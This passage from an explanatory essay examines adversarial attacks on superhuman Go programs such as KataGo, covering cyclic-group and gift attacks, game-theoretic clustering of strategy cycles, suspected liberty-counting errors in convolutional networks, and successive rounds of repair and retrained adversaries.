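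Other players end up in the same layer as KataGo and the novice. A professional who doesn't know the cyclic attack loses to KataGo, so can't be in a higher layer, and beats the novice, so can't be in a lower one. The same argument applies to every club player and older program that loses to KataGo and beats the novice, so a single layer would contain nearly the whole range of ordinary Go skill.

This does little to weaken the argument of Czarnecki and colleagues, who use layers only as a simplified case. They point out that every finite game is layered if a single layer is allowed, although the structure is then useless. Their measurements use Nash clusters instead.

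### Where Nash clustering puts the Go players

Let *a*, *b* and *c* now stand for expected scores (wins minus losses, per game) instead of log-odds. The adversary scores *a* against KataGo, KataGo scores *b* against the human, and the human scores *c* against the adversary. In an equilibrium that uses all three, each player must break even against the mixture:

- adversary: *a* × (KataGo's weight) = *c* × (human's weight)
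- KataGo: *b* × (human's weight) = *a* × (adversary's weight)
- human: *c* × (adversary's weight) = *b* × (KataGo's weight)

The weights of the adversary, KataGo and the human are therefore proportional to *b*, *c* and *a*, so each player's weight depends on the pairing between the other two. With the win rates used earlier, 97 per cent for the adversary and an illustrative 99 per cent for the other two, *a* is 0.94 and *b* and *c* are 0.98. The weights are about 34 per cent each for the adversary and KataGo and 32 per cent for the human, so all three form one cluster.

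A rating based on this equilibrium can't separate them either. If a strategy's rating is its expected score against the equilibrium mixture, all strategies with positive weight in the mixture get the same rating. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) proves this and calls it the grouping property. Here KataGo, the adversary and the novice would all be rated zero.

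The size of the cluster is a poor measure of how strong the cycle is. If the adversary won only 51 per cent of its games against KataGo, the human's weight would fall to 1 per cent, but the cluster would still have three members. At 49 per cent it would split into three clusters, with KataGo first, the human second and the adversary third. Leela Zero would also rank first if it replaced KataGo, with the other two in the same order, because the adversary rarely beat Leela Zero even though it has the same weakness.

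If these players are joined by a patched KataGo that beats the adversary and the human and breaks even with the original, always playing the patched version is an equilibrium. An even mixture of the two KataGos is also an equilibrium, as long as the patched version beats the adversary by at least as much as the adversary beats the original. Nash clustering uses the most evenly spread equilibrium, so it then puts both KataGos in the top cluster. Of the two remaining players, the human beats the adversary.

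Suppose someone then trains a new adversary that beats both KataGos, loses to the human and breaks even with the old adversary. If we assume for simplicity that every win is certain, the equilibrium gives the new adversary and the human a third of the weight each, and the two KataGos a sixth each. The old adversary loses to this mixture and drops to the bottom.

| Players included | Clusters, from the top | Sizes |
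|---|---|---|
| KataGo, adversary, human | all three together | 3 |
| The same, plus a patched KataGo | both KataGos; human; adversary | 2, 1, 1 |
| The same, plus a new adversary | both KataGos, new adversary and human; old adversary | 4, 1 |

The human falls out of the top cluster and then returns to it without playing any differently. An exploiter's place likewise depends on which other players are in the table. Small changes in the results can also change the ranking. If the new adversary did slightly worse against the patched KataGo than against the original, the original would drop from the top cluster to last place, below the old adversary, which beats it.

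The rule for choosing between equilibria also affects the answer. If the method used the least even equilibrium in the second row, the patched KataGo would be alone in the top cluster, and the original would share the next cluster with the adversary and the novice. Czarnecki and colleagues chose the most even equilibrium because it is unique, and they acknowledge that this choice can make the top look wider than necessary.

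Published results for the earlier pass attack also produce an odd clustering. When both versions played without search, the KataGo patched against early passing won only 456 of 1,000 games against the original. This completes a strategy cycle in which the original beats the patched version, the patched version beats the pass adversary, and the pass adversary beats the original. These three agents make up the top cluster, where the pass adversary has a weight of about 4 per cent. The novice who beat that adversary would be in the next cluster down, assuming that the novice loses to both KataGos.

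*Deviation Ratings* offers a partial remedy, a rating that does not change when someone adds copies or mixtures of existing players. A newly trained adversary is neither a copy nor a mixture, so this guarantee does not cover it. The ratings also changed when the sample no longer covered the three basic strategies of a cyclic game, because the remaining strategies looked like a different kind of game.

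The AlphaGo results show the same dependence in Go. The strategy cycle described earlier includes Zen, the older program. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, found no cycles among the AlphaGo versions alone, only steady improvement from one to the next. A researcher who had tested only those versions would have concluded that strong Go play was transitive.

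### Superhuman but far from perfect

The spinning top is narrow near perfect play, but a program can beat every human without being close to perfect. KataGo may still be in a wide part of the top, where one would expect strategies to beat each other in cycles.

There is good evidence that KataGo is far from perfect. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested it on Go endgame puzzles for which a solver can calculate the best play exactly. Most of the board is already settled, and the solver divides the rest into independent areas. White can win each of the 22 original puzzles by half a point. With a strong network and 100 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in about 74 per cent of them. In matches against the solver that started from a larger and easier set of positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8 per cent of the time with 500 visits.

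More search did not reliably help. The strong network's success rate rose and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search budget towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo never settled on that move, and beyond 25,600 visits it spent almost all its search on a losing one.

Mathematicians designed these puzzles to be unusually close, so KataGo's error rate in ordinary endgames is probably much lower. But the puzzles come at the end of the game, after most of the hard decisions, and they don't involve cyclic groups, so KataGo also makes other kinds of mistakes.

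KataGo's gains from extra search also suggest that it is not close to perfect play, since a nearly perfect player would have little left to gain. In games between KataGo networks, Wang and colleagues found that ratings rose almost in a straight line with each doubling of visits. Their line for an early network rises about 150 points per doubling, so the network would win about 70 per cent of its games against a copy with half the search.

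Programs can seem close to perfect until someone solves the game. Husna and Müller cite Awari, a board game in which players move seeds between pits. Its two best programs were thought to play almost perfectly, but a complete solution of the game showed that they chose a correct move only 82 and 87 per cent of the time. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites a similar argument by Zhou and Riis, who think that self-play can produce champions that never become true experts, especially in games where perfect play depends on a hidden overall pattern.

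So KataGo is almost certainly not at the tip. This explains why it can lose, but not why it loses to a program ranked at 17 kyu. Thousands of Elo points separate a novice from KataGo, and a spinning top with cycles only among players of similar strength can't include a cycle that spans this range. The result would fit only if perfect play were so far above KataGo that the whole range counted as roughly one height.

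This defence also weakens an estimate in the 2020 paper. Czarnecki and colleagues compared the AI projects behind several famous game programs and estimated how much of the spinning top each had to explore, assuming that the projects produced roughly the best agents possible. The defence needs a separate measure of distance from perfect play, because if every agent that loses to an exploiter automatically counts as too weak for the narrow part, no exploit could ever contradict the hypothesis.

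### A wider top than the samples showed

Tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10<sup>567</sup> strategies that behave differently, so the sample of agents may have left out some kinds of strong player and made the top look narrower than it is. Even on the 3-by-3 Go board, Czarnecki and colleagues found clusters with several members among the strongest strategies, which they attributed to the board's symmetries.

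*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) analyzed two sets of Go agents. Seven versions of AlphaGo formed a fully transitive order. A sample of agents on the 3-by-3 board, chosen to cover many levels of skill, was strongly cyclical, and one fairly strong agent near the top belonged to cycles with several groups of others. The boards differ too much for a direct comparison. Omidshafiei and colleagues also point out that developers trained the AlphaGo agents to win, so the AlphaGo results describe the training process better than they describe Go.

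Czarnecki and colleagues concede something similar about StarCraft II. Every later agent in AlphaStar's league learned to beat the earliest ones, which ended up at the bottom as if they had been trying to lose. The table therefore shows the shape produced by AlphaStar's training, which may differ from that of StarCraft itself.

The cycle of KataGo, the adversary and the novice is weak evidence for a wide top, because only one of its members is strong. Wang and colleagues were looking for this kind of result, so finding one cycle is little evidence of how many exist. The cycle of KataGo, Pelrine and a professional who doesn't know the cyclic attack is more relevant, because if a weaker professional who knew the attack took Pelrine's place, all three players would be at professional level or above. Nobody has played these matches as a set, but each result is easy to predict.

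The Go results show that strategy cycles can reach professional strength, which is higher than one might guess from the human chess data. How wide the spinning top is at that level depends on how many different cycles exist there. The cyclic attack provides one kind, and people have also used it to beat other programs, including FineArt and Sai. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* adds an adversary that wins in a different way. Two kinds are still far fewer than the huge clusters that the hypothesis expects in the middle of the top.

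### A shape for ordinary players

The spinning top may be a good description of players who try to play well in general but a poor one of opponents built to beat a single program. The human chess and Xiangqi data fit this view because they come from people who play many opponents. Professionals prepare for particular rivals, but those rivals change their play, and a frozen network cannot.

The 2020 paper gives some support to this distinction. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm required to beat certain opponents may find "very weak strategies that satisfy the constraint". Their examples are the exploiters in AlphaStar's league and the tricks people used to beat OpenAI Five. They argue that strategy cycles can affect learning algorithms much more than they affect human players. Their account fits the cyclic adversary fairly well, which was developed more than two years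 later.

Their own training experiment carried this risk because the learner always added the weakest strategy that beat the current population on average. In the table of three Go players, a learner that starts with KataGo alone must choose the adversary next, then the human, and then KataGo again. If the population instead contains KataGo and the human, who is a novice, the adversary averages (0.94 − 0.98)/2, or −0.02, and narrowly fails to qualify. A patched KataGo does qualify, since it breaks even with the original and beats the human.

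AlphaStar's exploiters fit the same account. Omidshafiei and colleagues analysed 888 agents from its league and found that one group consisted mainly of specialised exploiters. Most of the league exploiters were grouped with the main agents, which were generally stronger. The payoff table still had a spinning-top shape. However, AlphaStar's exploiters began as competent players, unlike the Go adversaries.

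Limiting the spinning top to ordinary players seems to fit the published results best, but it narrows the hypothesis. Czarnecki and colleagues define the spinning top over all the strategies in a game and deliberately include agents that try to lose, so they can't exclude adversaries merely for playing oddly. The distinction between ordinary and purpose-built players can also change over time. Once Pelrine and others had published the cyclic attack, any club player could learn it, so a table of results between ordinary players from 2024 could contain a cycle that a table from 2021 did not.

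### Measurements that would tell these explanations apart

The first thing to measure is how far the victim is from perfect play. Elo ratings alone don't show this, because they have no natural zero. Adding the same number to every rating leaves the predicted results unchanged. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) solves this for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, by setting the rating of the program MoHex to zero. MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so every other agent's rating on those boards measures its distance from perfect play.

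Researchers could train Hex agents to many different distances from zero, then use the same amount of computation to train an adversary against each one. They would rate the adversaries against a fixed panel of players not used in training, so adding an adversary would not change any player's height.

If KataGo loses to a novice-level program mainly because it is far from perfect, adversaries that do badly against the panel should beat agents far from perfect play but stop winning well before agents become perfect. Their win rate must fall at some point, because nobody beats a perfect player, so the useful result would be the distance from perfect play at which they stop winning.

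In a second experiment, researchers could require the adversary to be good at the game by training it partly against the victim and partly against the panel, much as the restricted responses in poker gave up some winnings for safety. If such an adversary still beat agents close to zero, and lost to other strong agents that those victims beat, the spinning top would be wide at its upper end, because every member of the cycle would be strong. If only adversaries that ignored the panel could win, the spinning top would hold for good all-round players but not for specialists.

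Each experiment would need many games per pairing, because a cluster can split when one win rate crosses 50 per cent. Tuyls and colleagues calculated how reliable an equilibrium is when it is based on a limited number of games. For three AlphaGo versions with 63 to 133 games per pairing, they could guarantee with only 78 per cent confidence that no player would gain more than 0.3 wins per game by abandoning the calculated equilibrium. The guarantee covers chance variation in the results but not the effect of a player missing from the table.

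Hex has no captures, so it has nothing like a cyclic group, and a result in Hex might not carry over to Go. Exact solvers for Go handle only small boards and special endgames. A small Go board with room for a loop around an enemy group would be a closer test than Hex, but no published experiment appears to have tried this.

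## What the defeated Go agents get wrong

KataGo loses to an opponent that novices beat, but the game results don't show what KataGo misunderstands. It may have a shallow flaw, an error confined to a narrow set of situations, which a local fix would remove while leaving its general understanding intact. Or it may have a competence gap, a general concept that is missing or wrong, which would produce new errors each time someone fixed a known one.

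The two possibilities predict different results in four tests.

| Test | Shallow flaw | Competence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent more search | The error disappears | The error persists |
| Try other, independently trained agents | They do not share the error | They share it |
| Teach the attack to a person | There is no general idea to teach | The person can use the idea in new positions |
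| Repair the agent | A local fix ends the problem | The problem returns in new forms |

No single test is decisive. Enough search would correct any error, so the useful result of the first test is how much search the correction takes. Programs trained by the same method could share even a narrow error. People can learn a trap that works in only one opening, so the third test is informative only if the idea works against different opponents and in different positions.

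Two of KataGo's other weaknesses look shallow. The pass attack stops working once KataGo uses 32 visits, and KataGo stopped misplaying the Flying Dagger opening after Wu added positions from it to the training run. Researchers have run the first three tests of the cyclic attack on agents with no defence against it, but the fourth requires an agent that someone has tried to repair.

### Counting liberties round a loop

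Wu suspects that KataGo's network learned a way of counting liberties that fails when a group loops round and joins itself. The network is convolutional. Each layer updates its description of a point using only that point and its immediate neighbours, so information spreads across the board one point per layer. KataGo also has components that combine information from the whole board in one layer. These help the network estimate who is ahead, but they are presumably much less useful for tracing a single group.

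According to *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu described the suspected method on a Go forum under the username lightvector. It amounts to starting at any stone, following the group in every direction, and adding up the liberties until the group ends.

Suppose 20 black stones form a line in which each stone touches only the one before and the one after. White stones fill all the surrounding points except five, which are next to stones 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. At each step, the network passes a number from every stone to the one before it. That number is the stone's own liberties plus the number it has received from the stone after it. The estimate at stone 1, calculated the same way, reaches 5 after 16 steps and stays there because the line ends at stone 20.

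If the line is bent round the edge of a six-by-six square so that stone 20 touches stone 1, with the same five liberties, numbers reach stone 1 from both sides. After 8 steps, each side has contributed two liberties, which together with stone 1's own liberty give the correct total of 5. But the numbers keep moving. By step 12, each side has started to add liberties that the other has already contributed, and by step 20 the numbers from each side have gone all the way round the loop and added stone 1's own liberty again.

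| Steps | Estimate at stone 1, open line | Estimate at stone 1, loop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 16 | 5 | 9 |
| 20 | 5 | 11 |
| 40 | 5 | 21 |

If the white stones surrounding the loop have seven liberties, Black is behind in the capturing race and has to defend. A network that counted 9 or 11 liberties for Black would evaluate the loop as safe.

To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones it had already included, which would use more of its capacity. It counts small loops correctly, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops are common in training.

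Large loops are rare. Wu estimates that those whose safety is in doubt arise in less than 0.1 per cent of ordinary games, which would be at most about 57,000 of the 56.6 million games on which the 2022 network trained. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. Even when the method miscounts, the group often survives, so the error does no harm and training does little to correct it.

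Wu called this description an oversimplification but was more than 70 per cent confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason for the failure.

The usual way of judging eyes can also fail when a group forms a loop. An eye is false if the opponent can capture some of the stones around it and so force its owner to fill it. In the Go Magic interview, Wu describes a common rule of thumb that an eye is false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule works because the stones around such an eye usually have no other connection to one another. In a loop, they also connect through the rest of the loop, so the opponent cannot capture them separately. Two eyes that look false can then keep the whole group alive, a shape that Go players call a two-headed dragon.

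A network that relied on this rule would judge a living loop dead, while a network that overcounted liberties would judge a doomed loop safe. KataGo makes both mistakes. A poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* argues that this is typical of a network that has not learned a concept, and gives the ladder as another example. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a stone many moves ahead can decide whether the group escapes. Go programs sometimes try to escape when the ladder would capture the group, and sometimes give the group up when it would not.

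### Changing one stone

In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 blog post, Wu described a simple test of whether the loop causes KataGo's errors. Wu edited many positions that KataGo misjudged, breaking the loop while keeping the inner group trapped, and the errors went away. Such edits are possible because stones on a diagonal can block a path without being connected. One reader doubted that the loop was the cause, because KataGo can solve other problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supported the explanation, since KataGo failed consistently only when a large loop was present.

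Wang and colleagues built three pairs of similar positions, one invented and two taken or adapted from real games, and compared what happened inside the network. In each pair, they broke the loop in one position by changing the colour of one or two stones or moving one stone a single point. The edits left the best next move and every group's liberties and fate the same, and changed the score by at most one point. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two positions very differently.

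Each layer of the 2022 network has 256 channels, and each channel holds one number, called an activation, for every point on the board. When the researchers broke the loop, the activations in two or three channels of layer 26 changed across the entire board. They found no comparable change in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when they compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on cyclic positions.

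The same channels changed less in the pair where the looped group was safe anyway. They showed no unusual change in a control pair, where the loop was already broken in both versions.

The activation results show that a few channels respond to the loop, but not that the network counts liberties twice. A liberty count would most naturally appear at the group's stones. These channels changed across the whole board, which looks more like a later judgement about who is winning. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the original error may lie in an earlier layer. Wu's edits are better evidence because they cover more positions and rule out the trapped inner group as the cause, but they don't identify the faulty calculation either.

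The adversary's results on smaller boards fit the idea that the loop has to be large. It builds loops only on boards of 12 by 12 or more, and those are also the only boards on which it beats KataGo at 8,192 visits.

### How far search helps

KataGo loses less often to the cyclic adversary when it searches more, but this doesn't show that search helps it evaluate loops. With more search, KataGo is also harder for the adversary to predict, and it may simply form fewer loops. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost using 1,600 visits per move. An expert found the last position in each game from which KataGo could still have won. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits at those positions and recorded which move it ranked first.

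| Visits | Winning move | Unclear | Losing move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

More search clearly helped, and 500,000 visits is practical for someone who can wait a few minutes. But these positions came from an older version of the adversary, which had trained only against opponents using at most 256 visits.

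The finished adversary sets traps that are harder to see than the older version's. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by each version against KataGo at ten million visits, counting the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture. The average was 6.4 for the older version and 8.4 for the finished one. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time.

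A couple of extra moves matter because the number of possible continuations multiplies with each move. If a search considered five moves at every turn, it would need about 16,000 visits to follow every line six moves deep, nearly 10 million for ten moves and 1.2 billion for thirteen. KataGo's search normally saves much of this work by concentrating its visits on good moves. But its network guides that choice, so if the network rates the loop as safe, few visits go to the moves that capture or save it. The network also makes the same mistake when it evaluates the positions at the ends of the other lines, until a line gets close to the capture.

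Wang and colleagues examined five games that the adversary won against KataGo at a million visits per move. They returned to KataGo's last chance to save each game and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five positions. At ten million visits an hour, one such search would take about four days.

The researchers chose these positions from games KataGo had lost, so the positions are harder than average. But they are not rare, because the adversary won 82 per cent of its games at a million visits. On this test, the cyclic attack seems to expose a competence gap much more than a shallow flaw, although search corrects some of the mistakes.

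### Other programs

Without any further training, the cyclic adversary beat Leela Zero in 6.1 per cent of games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142 games (3.5 per cent). Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At those settings, each won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits, roughly the point at which KataGo becomes superhuman. The adversary also planned its moves as if it were playing KataGo, so it kept predicting the wrong replies.

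With so few wins, the true rates could be anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent for Leela Zero and 1 to 8 per cent for ELF OpenGo. These results are weak evidence of how exploitable the two programs are, because nobody trained an adversary against them. But even a few wins show that both misjudge loops.

Wu already knew about the problem. Writing as lightvector, Wu says that ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero had a lot of trouble with cyclic groups in tests a couple of years before the attack. The adversary was the first automated player to steer games towards such positions.

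Leela Zero also has trouble with liberties outside loops. A comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* describes positions where it could not tell that a large group had only one liberty left. The commenter concludes that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" instead of a general method. If so, the loop errors would be part of a broader weakness in judging large groups.

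These programs have independent weights and training games, but their designs are similar because they all use convolutional networks and learned by AlphaZero's method. Yan-Ru Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, instead trained networks on a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server. One network was purely convolutional. In the other, three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks, which let every point on the board exchange information directly with every other point.

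Both networks then played on from 24 positions in which the cyclic adversary had already set up a loop against KataGo, with 30 games starting from each position. The attack succeeded in 70 per cent of games against the convolutional network and 24 per cent against the mixed network, so most of the positions were still defensible.

The researchers also measured how well each network predicted who would own each point at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0 everywhere, which favors neither player, would give an error of 1. So the convolutional network was confidently wrong, and the mixed network was less wrong but still slightly worse than predicting 0 everywhere.

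Both networks were far weaker than the 2022 KataGo, and the test did not show whether the adversary could have led them to form the loops. Still, the results show that the error can appear without self-play, and that its severity depends on how a network moves information across the board. Convolution cannot be the whole cause, because a self-trained Go agent with no convolutional layers also loses to a cyclic attack.

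### People who learned the attack

Pelrine could carry out the cyclic attack by hand, whereas some attacks on neural networks are impossible for a person to learn. For example, an image classifier can mistake one object for another because of faint noise that nobody could describe or reproduce.

*Human games* reports that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the KGS bot, JBXKata005. In the other game, Pelrine captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, far more than either needs to outplay a professional.

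In the KataGo game, Pelrine had built the inner group by move 36 and, by move 95, had arranged the surrounding stones so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the loop. Pelrine had surrounded the loop by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210. KataGo's mistake was therefore failing to defend the loop afterwards, not completing it.

Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. In the nine-stone game, the ring around the loop had many weak points, and the bot could easily have saved itself by capturing key stones or making eyes inside.

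A match in July 2026 shows how unusual that is. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in each game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Observers had thought that winning even one game would be a success. In the deciding game, Shin had five hours while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights, played carefully for territory and won by 11.5 points.

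The best human player narrowly beat KataGo at ordinary Go with a two-stone advantage, while an expert far below that level beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. The 2026 version was probably stronger, but that cannot explain most of the difference.

Pelrine's results satisfy the third test, because the attack worked against several programs and from different starting positions. They also show that the weakness is narrow, since KataGo's play in the rest of the game seems unaffected and is strong enough to beat any professional.

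### Rare data, a wrong concept or self-play

One explanation is that KataGo has seen too few cyclic groups. The pass adversary's network learned to judge its own strange positions, so more examples might be enough for KataGo too. One poster in the forum discussion found it encouraging that every known attack fell into a clear category, such as early passing or cyclic groups. A network might be able to learn each category in turn, with search making up for the remaining errors.

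But rare data does not explain why KataGo is so confident. In games the adversary wins, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before. A network that only lacked information could have been uncertain. KataGo seems instead to apply a rule that works for ordinary groups, as Wu's hypothesis suggests. Rare data and a wrong rule are compatible explanations, since the rule may have survived because loops are rare.

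The third explanation is that self-play is likely to leave gaps like this. Suppose the network rates Black's loop as safe when it is not. In self-play, the same network chooses White's moves, so White has no reason to surround the loop. Black ignores the loop, it survives to the end of the game, and the result enters the training data as another example of a safe loop. Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, consider self-play training the most likely remaining cause.

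This mechanism probably contributes, but it can't be necessary, because the convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games and had the same problem. It matters more here that large loops in danger are rare in both human games and self-play games.

The evidence from undefended agents favours the explanation that the network learned a wrong concept, and that loops were too rare in its training data to correct it. Training the network on more loops would test how deep this flaw is. If it only lacked examples, the extra ones should teach it to handle loops of every kind, but if it can't easily represent the right rule, the extra examples should mostly help with similar loops.

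Wu says in the interview that a two-headed dragon can fool people too, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it. According to Go Magic's account of the research problem, however, networks seem to need examples of every combination of liberties, eyes and neighbouring groups.

### Would a frozen human do any better?

The cyclic adversary had advantages that no human player's opponent gets. KataGo never learned from a loss, and the adversary could query its network throughout about a million training games. A person playing five games a day would take more than 500 years to play that many. Perhaps an exact copy of a world champion, prevented from learning and tested in the same way, would also lose to some opponent with little general skill.

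A human player who could not learn between games would almost certainly lose to some adversary too, because no human plays perfectly and such a player would never correct a mistake. The adversary's win rate is therefore poor evidence that KataGo understands Go less well than people do. A better comparison would look at the kind of mistake and how readily other players make it.

The adversary beat both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo by the same method without having trained against either. The human equivalent would be a trick that someone found by playing a million games against a copy of one champion and that also worked on other champions. That isn't impossible, since people share misconceptions too. Pelrine's wins are only partial evidence here, because Pelrine needed no access to the programs' networks but learned the trick from an adversary that did need it.

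Tseng and colleagues call a Go agent human-robust if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not commit. KataGo fails that test, but the test favours people. Professionals regularly make mistakes that KataGo would avoid, so they would fail a version with the roles reversed.

The objection is weakest on thinking time, because freezing KataGo stops it from learning between games but not from searching during one. In each of five positions, KataGo searched with a billion visits and failed to find a saving move. In the typical game that Pelrine analysed, a human anywhere near KataGo's usual strength would have found one easily.

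No experiment has tested people who cannot learn from one game to the next, and a program that imitates people is a poor substitute. Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on strong players' games, and it learned to choose similar moves but still misjudged loops of stones. A person who forgot each game afterward could still notice, partway through the next one, that a large group was running out of liberties.

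## What attempted repairs show about the depth of the flaw

A repair can show whether an agent has a shallow flaw or a competence gap, but only if someone then trains a new adversary against the repaired version.

The rule against early passing ended the pass attack but introduced a small weakness in seki positions. When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched program, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, using the cyclic attack instead.

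The rule works by bypassing the network, so the network's errors about when to pass no longer matter. The network still makes those errors, and later researchers switched the rule on when they trained adversaries against victims with fewer than 100 visits, because the adversaries might otherwise have relearned the pass attack.

A similar rule for cyclic groups would be hard to write, because whether a loop is safe can depend on a capturing race many moves long. The published repairs are therefore meant to improve how the network itself evaluates positions.

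### Training on hand-written loops

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy, much as Wu had done for the Flying Dagger opening. As online players found more loops that KataGo misjudged, Wu added those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

Ordinary self-play rarely reaches positions where a loop is in danger. Starting games with the loop already surrounded gets around this, because the capture is then often only a few moves away. Some of these games will end with the loop captured even if the network evaluates it as safe, and those results correct the value head.

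The repair worked against the attack it targeted, and the original adversary never beat the December 2023 network. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that adversaries trained further against the newer networks did beat them. The table's last column compares the adversary's total training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with KataGo's.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Share of KataGo's training computation |
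|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

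The first share is lower than the 14 per cent that Wang and colleagues calculated because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversaries trained for different lengths of time and in different ways, so the rise from 47 to 75 per cent at 4,096 visits does not mean that the networks got worse.

The May 2024 result is the most informative because Wu had repaired the network twice by then. In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 network. The cyclic adversary that had won 65 per cent of games against the December network won only 3 per cent against the repaired one. Tseng and colleagues then went back to the May 2023 adversary and trained it for another 293 V100 GPU-days. KataGo was trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days between the May 2023 and May 2024 networks, but the new adversary still won most of its games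 against the May 2024 network. The researchers stopped training while its win rate was still rising, because games against a victim that searches heavily take a lot of compute to generate.

The new adversary lures KataGo into a longer, larger loop. It also won 35 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained specifically against that network did. KataGo was therefore already vulnerable to larger loops before the second repair.

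The extra positions did make KataGo harder to attack. The unrepaired network lost 72 per cent of its games to the original adversary at ten million visits, whereas the December 2023 network lost 27 per cent to the adversary trained against it at 65,536 visits. That adversary also built almost the same shape inside the loop every time, so Tseng and colleagues suspected that the repair had left attackers fewer ways to win.

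None of this improved the adversaries' ordinary play. *Positional adversarial training* lists ten sampled games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The adversary won five by 120.5 to 179.5 points and lost the other five by 88.5 to 158.5 points.

Pelrine learned to beat the December 2023 network by hand, but it was harder than before. Copying the adversary trained against that network took more than 20 attempts, with KataGo at only 512 visits. The successful attempt depended on disguising the last threat to the loop with a move that also threatened to capture some stones at its edge, which would be natural for a player who wasn't attacking the loop. Copying the larger loops was easier, and Pelrine won on the third attempt with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

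### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness that does not involve loops. To look for new kinds of attack, Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary from an early checkpoint of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to build loops. The new adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for nothing.

For example, a group that the adversary appears to have lost might have three points in a row inside its territory, with a KataGo stone on the middle point and the other two empty.

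1. KataGo adds a stone at one end, making a pair with a single liberty at the other end.
2. The adversary plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo wants to play in the middle again and capture the adversary's new stone. This would leave the board exactly as it was before step 1, so superko makes the move illegal.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses its next turn to make an eye. The group that looked dead now has two eyes and lives.

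KataGo gains nothing from step 1 even when the recapture is legal, so a human would simply not play there.

In one sampled game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 per cent by move 24. It first offered the adversary two stones at move 206, when this was harmless, and kept doing so. At move 263 the adversary made an eye elsewhere, which meant that another such offer would save its whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and was still ahead, but it repeated the mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

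Wu, who discussed the result online, calls this a blind spot two or three moves deep, shared by the policy head and the value head. The shape occurs fairly often in normal games, but there a different order of moves makes it harmless, and the exact version of the superko rule almost never affects the outcome. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed, and guesses that the network has overgeneralised from the ordinary cases.

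KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by superko. But when KataGo offers the gift, the recapture is still two moves away and not yet illegal, so the network would have to predict the ban.

Search corrects this mistake much more easily than the misjudged loops because the mistake is so short. The adversary won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but its win rate fell sharply above about 1,024. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at one visit but failed at 256 and 512 visits. To fall for it at those settings, KataGo has to rate the gift highly enough to play it without searching long enough to find the reply, which is hard for a person to arrange.

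Local repair also seems to work. After Wu added positions from the attack to the training run, the gift adversary won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The flaw behind the gift attack therefore looks shallow. But nobody has reported retraining the gift adversary against the repaired network, and the cyclic adversaries' win rates also fell close to zero after each repair until someone retrained them.

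### Nine rounds of attack and defence

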